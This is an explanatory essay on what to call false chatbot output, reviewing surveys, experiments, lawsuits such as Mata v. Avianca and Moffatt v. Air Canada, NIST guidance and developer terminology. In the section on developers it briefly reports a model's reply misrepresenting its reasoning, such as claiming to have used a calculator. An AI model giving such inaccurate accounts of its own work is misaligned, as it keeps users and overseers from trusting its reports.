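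Factual errors accounted for 38% of the 350 complaints. One travel guide, for example, said that Paris was the capital of England. Another 25% concerned nonsensical or irrelevant output, such as a list of farm animals in reply to a request for a science-fiction plot. Invented information, the category closest to the soil chemist's date of birth, made up 15%. One user complained that a recipe app had invented a spice called "solar-salt". The rest included contradictions, endless repetition and pictures of people with three hands. The study uses "hallucination" more broadly than most researchers do, since many of these faults are not false statements.

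The reviewers themselves mostly used plain words. "Wrong" occurred 150 times in the complaints, "incorrect" 120 times, "false" 95 times and "made up" 70 times. The first three describe only the answer. "Made up" also suggests that the answer had no proper source, which is much of what "confabulation" is meant to convey, and readers understand it.

Despite its title, the study does not show whether users speak of lying more often than of hallucinating. Massenon and colleagues list the most distinctive words and phrases in the complaints, and neither "lying" nor "hallucination" is among them. "Lie" is a keyword in one of the themes their software identified, alongside "invented" and "fabricated". But the search terms they give as examples include "bot is lying" and not "hallucination", so a comparison would have favoured "lying". The search terms also included "made up" and "wrong info", which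 probably raised the counts for those phrases.

The same problem affects the study's finding about ratings. Reviews that reported a hallucination gave an average of 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI features. Some of this difference comes from the selection, because the program that chose reviews for the researchers to read gave priority to those with low ratings and negative language, though users very likely do dislike false answers. Massenon and colleagues also estimate that 1.75% of the 20,000 reviews reported hallucinations, but they read only 1,000 of them, so this figure is a minimum.

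### Blame and trust after a false answer

For *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had received answers from ChatGPT that they considered deceptive. When asked who was responsible, 50.45% chose ChatGPT's designers or creators, 21.36% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose the users.

These figures would be more useful if some participants had been asked the same questions with a neutral word in place of "deceptive". "Deceptive" suggests that somebody did something wrong, and people who had met false answers but didn't consider them deceptive could not take part. Zhan and colleagues also applied the word to faults that few people would call deception. The most common complaints were that answers were too simple (53.64% of participants) and that information was outdated (42.27%). Zhan and colleagues don't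 think that ChatGPT intends to deceive anyone. They use "banal deception" for false beliefs that arise from the way people interact with a technology. But about a fifth of the participants held the software responsible, and the survey cannot show whether fewer would have done so if they had been asked about "errors".

After receiving an answer they called deceptive, 54.1% of respondents kept using ChatGPT as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped.

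*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey by Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe that used the word "hallucination", found a similar mixture of reactions. The 192 participants were mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 187 of them used language models. Among those users, 82% already knew of the concept and 68% had noticed a hallucination themselves. Trust was unchanged for 49% of them, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%. Some adjusted their trust to the task. One trusted the information completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70–80% when it had to be right.

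The survey included an example of a hallucination, which appears to have changed some participants' minds. One wrote that they now doubted every answer an AI had ever given them. Ryser and colleagues think that such people had not known that hallucinations existed. They were probably reacting to the news that chatbots invent things, so "error" or "confabulation" might have had the same effect. An experiment on the words has to separate the effect of learning about the fault from the effect of its name.

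### Do human-like descriptions increase trust?

One objection to "hallucination" is that it makes software sound like a person, so people will trust it too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, tested the general form of this idea on 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two drones, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one in human-like terms and one in plainer terms. One description of an email assistant called Cameron said it was "powered by artificial intelligence", where the other said "automatic pattern matching".

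Each participant saw all eight pairs of products. In each pair, one product, chosen at random, had its human-like description and the other had its plain one. Participants answered one or both of two questions: which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, and which would give its users better output. If the style of the description made no difference, people would choose a product equally often under either description.

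When people chose for themselves, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51% to 49%), a difference that was not statistically significant. If we treat all the choices as independent, which is a simplification because each person made eight, the true figure for the human-like descriptions is probably between 49.6% and 52.4%. The experiment therefore makes a large general effect of this kind of wording unlikely.

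The wording affected preferences for some products. Participants preferred human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants. They preferred the plain description of a legal program called Judy, but the human-like description of its competitor. For drones, they preferred plain descriptions in the first round, but the preference disappeared in the second, when Inie and colleagues changed the type of human-like language used for each pair. With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance, so the results for single products need repeating.

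Some participants misunderstood the plain descriptions. One distrusted "AI" and preferred Cameron because it seemed not to be AI, although "automatic pattern matching" described the same technology. Plain words can mislead people who don't connect them with what they already know. Someone who reads that a chatbot makes "errors" might imagine a bug that the next update will fix.

The study tested descriptions of products rather than names for their faults. A human-like word such as "remembers" in an advertisement presents the product as capable, while "hallucinates" describes a failure. The participants also never used the products, so the results show which description they found more trustworthy, not how they would treat the chatbot's answers.

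### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) measured both beliefs and behaviour in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The fourth group watched nothing. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word, the tool video showed practical uses, and the companion video suggested that a model could connect with people socially.

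Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. The companion group gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the others. The difference was about half a point for both cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). There was no reliable difference for bodily capacities.

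Greater belief in a mind did not bring greater trust. The companion group rated its trust in the output of language models at 4.31, below the tool group's 4.77. Belief and trust therefore need to be measured separately, although critics of "hallucination" often assume that a word suggesting a mind will also make people rely on the software.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a task. Participants answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions, reading a response from a fictitious language model called Theta before each answer. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One said that people could dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving was completely banned in the area. The researchers measured reliance by whether participants' final answers agreed with Theta's.

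| Video | Agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The companion video again raised people's ratings of language models' mental capacities, but the small differences in overall reliance could easily be due to chance. The margins of error were about five percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

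The machine video did make a difference when Theta contradicted itself. Across all groups, participants agreed with 62% of the inconsistent responses, but those who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57%. The video didn't make them more careful with consistent responses. They agreed with 87% of these, compared with 85% across all groups. The video seems to have helped people act on a visible warning sign. A wrong date of birth in a fluent and consistent sentence has no such sign, and the experiment provides no evidence that the video would help anyone catch it.

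A five-minute explanatory video is also a much stronger treatment than one word, so if the video barely changed how much people relied on Theta, one word in a warning will probably have a small effect too. However, Chen and colleagues did not test repeated exposure, and people who follow the news may have read "hallucination" hundreds of times. The questions also had low stakes. Someone asking about a medicine might pay more attention to how the warning describes the fault.

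### How to test the words directly

None of these experiments compared "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". A direct test could use a task like Theta's and add a warning at the start. One group would read, "Some of this chatbot's answers are hallucinations." Other groups would read the same sentence with "confabulations", "bullshit" or "errors" instead. "Errors" is the control, because it gives the same information without a metaphor. A final group would see no warning, to show how much of any effect comes from learning that the chatbot can be wrong.

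Half of the people in each warned group should also read the same definition: "These are statements that sound convincing but are false." Many people don't know what "confabulation" means, and without a definition they might ignore the warning or look the word up. If the words had different effects only when the definition was missing, the cause would be unfamiliarity and not the metaphor. The experiment needs nine groups, eight for the four words with and without the definition and one that sees no warning.

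The questions should cover both famous and obscure people, with right and wrong answers about each. Participants would earn a small bonus for every correct final answer and could open a reliable reference page before deciding, though this would take some time. The researchers could then record whether people checked, which is better than asking them, because people may sincerely report more checking than they do. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, for example, 44% said that they occasionally verified ChatGPT's answers and 9% that they always did, but nobody observed them doing it.

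Each claim about the words predicts a different result:

| Claim | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Hallucination" makes people excuse the company | How participants divide 100 points of blame among the developer, the chatbot and the user after a costly wrong answer | The developer gets fewer points than with "errors" |
| "Hallucination" makes people think that the chatbot has a mind | Ratings of mental capacities, as in Chen and colleagues' study | Higher ratings than with "errors" |
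| "Confabulation" tells people that the chatbot fills gaps | How often participants check answers about famous and obscure people | More extra checking of the obscure ones than with "errors" |
| "Bullshit" makes people more careful | Agreement with right and wrong answers | Less agreement with wrong answers and about the same with right ones |

The last two measurements test whether a word helps people to be more careful with the answers that are likely to be wrong. A warning that made participants reject Einstein's correct date of birth as often as the soil chemist's wrong one would have increased distrust without improving their judgement. Hicks and colleagues might still defend such a warning, since they think the same process produces both answers. But participants who had to check everything would lose time on answers that were nearly always right.

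The researchers should also ask participants to explain in their own words why the chatbot gave a wrong answer. Two people may give the developer the same number of points for different reasons. One may think the program has a bug, while the other thinks the company sold a guessing machine as a reference book. A few questions about people who hear voices or have dementia could test the stigma argument with little extra effort.

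The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that 30% of the people warned about "errors" check an obscure answer. The researchers would need roughly 350 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% if the warning used another word, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise to 35%, they would need nearly 1,400 in each group. Using several questions per person would reduce these numbers, but groups of 150, as in Chen and colleagues' second study, could easily miss a small effect.

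Researchers should ask participants which word they prefer only after measuring everything else. Participants may find "bullshit" funny or "confabulation" pompous and still check more answers after reading a warning that uses that word. A second session a few weeks later, with no new warning, would show whether any difference lasts.

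## Court cases, official guidance and company documents: who is held responsible

Nobody has yet tested whether the word "hallucination" leads readers to excuse a chatbot's maker. But judges and regulators have had to decide who is responsible for particular false outputs, and their decisions show how much the word mattered.

In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater gave three reasons why the choice of word matters. A misleading word gives people a wrong idea of how the technology works. A word from human psychology encourages them to treat a chatbot as a person, as happened when a Google employee came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Finally, people who think of the program as an agent may blame it for harm and overlook its programmers or the people using it.

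Tshilidzi Marwala made the third point more sharply in *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (United Nations University, August 2025), arguing that the word "lets developers and companies off the hook".

Naomi Klein had made a broader charge in the Guardian in May 2023. According to ArnoldIT's *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* (2023), she believes that AI's advocates chose the word "hallucination" to keep alive a myth that AI will save humanity, and that AI's makers are the ones hallucinating. Romero (2023) reports that she asked why they did not say "algorithmic junk" or "glitches". Her account of the word's origin is doubtful, because engineers were using it in the 1980s, long before companies sold chatbots. Companies may still have kept it because it suited them. "Glitch" would not have been much better, since it also suggests that a system has briefly stopped working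 properly.

*AI isn't "hallucinating." We are*, an essay in the newsletter Untangled, connects the complaint to older work on accountability. In 1995 Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science, wrote that people blame the computer when they cannot find the person who should be accountable, partly because so many people contribute to a large system and partly because people accept bugs as normal. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes blame going to the user instead. She calls a user who is blamed for a system they could barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

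If "hallucination" draws blame away from companies by treating the chatbot as an agent, "bullshit" should do so at least as much. Bullshitting is something a speaker does, and people blame a bullshitter more readily than someone who hallucinates. Hicks and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT is "just bullshitting", and the headline of their article refers to "AI's Bullshitting" and "Its Mistakes". They could reply that they prefer the phrase "bullshit machine", and that a machine has a maker. They also concede that treating ChatGPT as a partner in conversation may be a pretense. This is a reasonable defence of the noun, but the chatbot is still the subject of the verb. "Model confabulation", one of the replacements Marwala suggests, also presents the model as the one acting.

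### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, usually worked in state courts and had poor access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of super search engine. He told it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit, then asked for supporting cases, and then for more.

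Six of the decisions it gave him did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over a man's death and turns into another man's claim that the airline kept him off an overbooked flight. The text also cites several other decisions that do not exist.

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, federal judge Castel ordered Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty and to write to Mata and each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. LoDuca had signed the filing after checking its style, without reading any of the cases it cited.

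Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he also had to find bad faith, which is more than carelessness. Much of his evidence for it came from what the lawyers did after the filing. Avianca's lawyers reported in March that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. When Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then submitted excerpts that Schwartz had collected from ChatGPT. They did not admit the truth until late May, and Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had done so in March or April.

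Castel called the cases "fake", "bogus" and "non-existent", and never used the word "hallucination". "Fake" was enough for his purposes, because a decision that does not exist is not existing law, however the citation came about. Legal commentators did describe the cases as hallucinated. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced the opening of his order under the headline *Sanctions Issued in Case Where Lawyers Cited ChatGPT-Hallucinated Precedents*.

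Schwartz gave the court a description of ChatGPT close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit. He had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it had replied that the case did "indeed exist". In May he cited this exchange as proof that ChatGPT had misled him. In June he claimed that the same replies had confirmed his suspicion that it was answering "without regard for the truth". Castel treated the change of story as further evidence of bad faith. The second description of ChatGPT may well have been accurate, but it could not help Schwartz, because a lawyer who suspects this of his source has more reason to tell the court.

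Schwartz was not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because her idea applies to people with less choice than he had. He couldn't control what ChatGPT wrote, but he had full control over what he filed and knew of free websites where he could look up a citation. The court did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for anything, because nobody had sued it.

### An airline that blamed its chatbot

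Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions, applied for the refund within a week, and spent months trying to get it.

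In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was the difference in fares and the rest was interest and fees. He found all five elements of negligent misrepresentation: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, the information was misleading, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and Moffatt lost money as a result.

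Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He considered the chatbot part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site. He saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

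Air Canada did try to shift responsibility to a machine, much as Marwala feared, but the word "hallucination" played no part in the attempt. An Air Canada employee had already admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot used "misleading words". The airline never explained what kind of program the chatbot was, so it may have been a language model or a program with a fixed set of badly written answers. Rivers did not need to know which, because the airline had the same duty for a chatbot as for an ordinary web page.

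This ruling supports only limited conclusions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, thought it extended existing law by a small step, since earlier cases had concerned tools with pre-programmed behaviour. Air Canada also relied on terms in its contract but never gave the tribunal a copy, so a company that produced its terms might do better.

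### A false accusation that its reader did not believe

In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. His case appears to have been the first of its kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

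In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation lawsuit. The law professor Goldman (2025) quotes her order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* and separates three grounds for the ruling, each enough on its own to decide the case.

Cason first held that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of actual facts without checking it. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read OpenAI's warnings. He also knew that the suit was more recent than the information available to his version of ChatGPT. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false.

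The second was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would make such errors. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took, which is strict liability and not negligence. Walters gave no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", which in American law means the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and Walters did not challenge this.

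The last ground was damage. Walters admitted that he had suffered none.

"Reckless disregard" is the closest concept in this area of law to Frankfurt's indifference to truth. Cason applied it to OpenAI, so she considered whether the company had tried to prevent false statements and did not need to ask, as philosophers do, whether ChatGPT cared about truth. A plaintiff could accept everything Hicks and colleagues say about the model and still lose on this point, because a company can work hard to make a program more accurate even if the program is indifferent to truth.

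The word "hallucination" was common in discussion of this case. Gibson Dunn, OpenAI's law firm, credited the win partly to the company's meticulous warnings about "the risks of hallucination". But MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes Cason as writing that ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information". That warning, which helped OpenAI win, contains no metaphor.

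A harsher label might even have helped OpenAI more. If ChatGPT had opened every conversation by warning that it was a bullshit machine with no concern for truth, Riehl would have had even less reason to believe the accusation, and Walters's case would have been weaker. This is a problem for critics who want to use a ruder word to make companies answerable. Goldman points out that this kind of lawsuit has little future if disclaimers are enough to defeat it. He also worries about judging OpenAI by industry practice, since a company of its size largely sets that practice. But because Walters's case was so weak, he thinks it offers only limited guidance.

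### Complaints under data-protection law

A warning is less clearly a defence under European data-protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep the personal data they process accurate, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. A person who complains under this rule does not have to show that a reader believed the false statement.

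In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb used the rule on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a story in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority and asked it to fine OpenAI and order the company to delete the output and adjust the model. noyb argued that a company cannot spread false information about people and add a small notice that some of it may be untrue. It used "hallucination" freely in publicising the complaint but still held OpenAI responsible.

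A year earlier, noyb had filed a complaint in Austria that closely resembles the soil chemist example. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date.

In disputes like these, what happens inside the model could affect the legal remedy. A right to correction works well for a database, where someone can find and replace a wrong date. If the model never stored a date and generates one each time, there is no entry to correct, and the company can only block the answer, supply the right date from elsewhere or train the model to decline to answer. A regulator would have to investigate whether the model stores the date, whichever word the parties used for the error. By the time of the Holmen complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called him a murderer, but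 noyb replied that the false data might still be in the model.

### What decided the rulings

| | *Mata* | *Moffatt* | *Walters* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct was at issue | The lawyers' | The airline's | The developer's |
| Warning | Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases | None, only a link to the correct page | Repeated notices from OpenAI |
| Reliance | Schwartz relied on the cases and defended them after the warning | Moffatt relied on the answer, reasonably | Riehl did not believe the answer |
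| Fault | Bad faith | Lack of reasonable care | None proved |
| Result | Lawyers and firm sanctioned | Airline liable | Developer not liable |

None of these results would have changed if everyone involved had said "confabulation", "bullshit" or "error". The rulings are too few, and the courts too scattered, to establish a general rule. They suggest that the charge that "hallucination" shifts blame is weaker in law than in ordinary talk, because a judge has to identify someone with a legal duty, and a chatbot cannot have one.

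Public education about false output can also shift responsibility away from companies, though it is worth having for other reasons. In *Walters*, Riehl's knowledge that ChatGPT makes things up protected OpenAI. As more people learn this, whichever word they learn it from, fewer will be able to claim that they reasonably believed what a chatbot told them, which would help the defendant in a similar case.

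Context limits this effect. Moffatt was checking an airline's rules on its own website, and a general awareness that chatbots make mistakes would not obviously have made that unreasonable. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a stranger's date of birth is in a weaker position.

### Why NIST wrote "confabulation"

The most prominent official document to reject the term "hallucination" is AI 600-1, the generative AI companion to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists twelve risks, the second of which is "confabulation", meaning the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users.

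NIST's definition of confabulation is much wider than the clinical one, and wider than either definition researchers have used to measure confabulation in models. It also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output. NIST counts a summary that misreports a patient's records as confabulation, even though the model had the facts and there was no gap to fill. It also counts a false explanation of how the system reached its answer.

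NIST never directly explains why it chose "confabulation". It comes closest in a footnote, where it notes that some commenters think "hallucination" and "fabrication" anthropomorphise these systems, and that this is itself a risk. It does not mention there that "confabulation" is also used to describe human patients. NIST treats the three words as names for the same thing and calls the other two colloquial, so it seems to have chosen "confabulation" more because it had the fewest unwanted associations than because of a theory about what causes false output.

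NIST calls confabulations "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", because the models approximate the statistical distribution of their training data. Bergstrom and Ogbunu made a similar point when they rejected "confabulation" for implying a malfunction. In another footnote in the same document, however, NIST suggests that organisations could group confabulation under technical risks, or "risk from malfunction". NIST offers this only as one possible scheme, but it brings back the idea of a fault.

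NIST addresses its suggested actions on confabulation to organisations. It suggests, for example, that they verify the sources and citations in a system's output before release and during use, and that they avoid judging the system's abilities from a few anecdotes. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a website on risk management, the actions come under all four headings of NIST's framework: govern, map, measure and manage. The site tells financial firms that an invented citation in a compliance document is a failure of governance, and that a firm without a testing programme is missing a documented NIST expectation. "Expectation" is a little strong, because NIST intends the framework for voluntary use. Both sources still treat false output as a problem for organisations to deal with, even though critics might call "confabulation" too gentle a word for it.

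HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, adopted NIST's term "confabulation" and its footnote, but gave a different reason for the choice. It said that confabulation is almost always unwanted, whereas hallucination is often a feature of probabilistic systems. This use of "hallucination" recalls the word's older sense in image processing. HITRUST therefore distinguishes between the two words, while NIST treats them as synonyms. A company that follows both documents would need to check which definition its auditor uses.

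### How developers describe the errors

Developers have mostly kept the word "hallucination". OpenAI used it in its March 2023 report on GPT-4, while acknowledging that it may suggest the model is like a person and give readers a wrong idea of how it learns. The report divided hallucinations into two kinds. A closed-domain hallucination adds information that is not in a text the user told the model to stick to, and an open-domain hallucination is a confident false claim about the world, made without reference to such a text.

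In the document that accompanied GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported a "hallucination rate", which it defined as the share of factual claims containing errors. It reported "deception" separately, for cases in which the model's reply misrepresents its reasoning or what it has done. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have used a calculator would count as deception. OpenAI thus uses "hallucination" for a false claim, whatever produced it, and applies the morally loaded word "deception" to the model's account of itself.

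OpenAI has used neither word in the product. In a notice below the text box, it tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. This wording is easier to understand than "hallucination", though it leaves the checking to users.

Publishing a hallucination rate could shift blame to the company rather than to the machine. *Untangled* cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people act recklessly if they foresee a likely harm and do nothing to prevent it, and negligently if they carelessly fail to consider it. A company that has measured its error rate cannot say that it did not foresee errors. It can point to its efforts to reduce them, as OpenAI did in the Walters case, and a court can then ask whether those efforts were good enough for the use it was selling.

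### "Careless speech" and a duty on providers

In 2024 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, proposed the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers from language models that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They worried less about spectacular falsehoods, such as the story about Holmen, than about small ones that nobody notices. One wrong date of birth does little harm, but millions of slightly wrong answers could gradually degrade what people collectively know.

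They then asked whether European law already obliges the providers of these models to tell the truth. They looked at human rights law, the EU's AI Act, and EU rules on online platforms and product liability. Most of the duties of truthfulness they found apply only to particular professions or sectors, not to general-purpose chatbots. They therefore proposed a new legal duty on providers, covering both specialised and general-purpose models.

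The phrase "careless speech" keeps the useful part of "bullshit" and avoids the dispute over whether a chatbot can care about truth. A company can care about truth, and it decides how to train the system and whether to sell it as a source of facts. If it makes those decisions without proper concern for accuracy, it has been careless. The phrase is imperfect because "speech" still raises the question of who is speaking.

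A legal duty to tell the truth also raises the problem of who decides what is true. A birth certificate can settle a date of birth, but on a disputed question of history or medicine, the duty could encourage a few companies to decide the answer for everyone, or to refuse to answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell saw this danger and wanted open, democratic processes to guide how providers align their models with truth. Such processes would be slow, and hard to organise for a product that answers questions on every subject.

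A narrower duty of reasonable care would avoid some of this. It would not make a company liable for every false sentence, as Cason said Walters's argument would, but someone would have to spell out what care involves. Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no such standard. Existing measures could supply part of one: checking citations before showing them, testing how often a system answers when it should decline, and correcting or blocking a false statement about a person once that person reports it. A court would not have to decide what to call the error before asking whether a provider had taken these measures.
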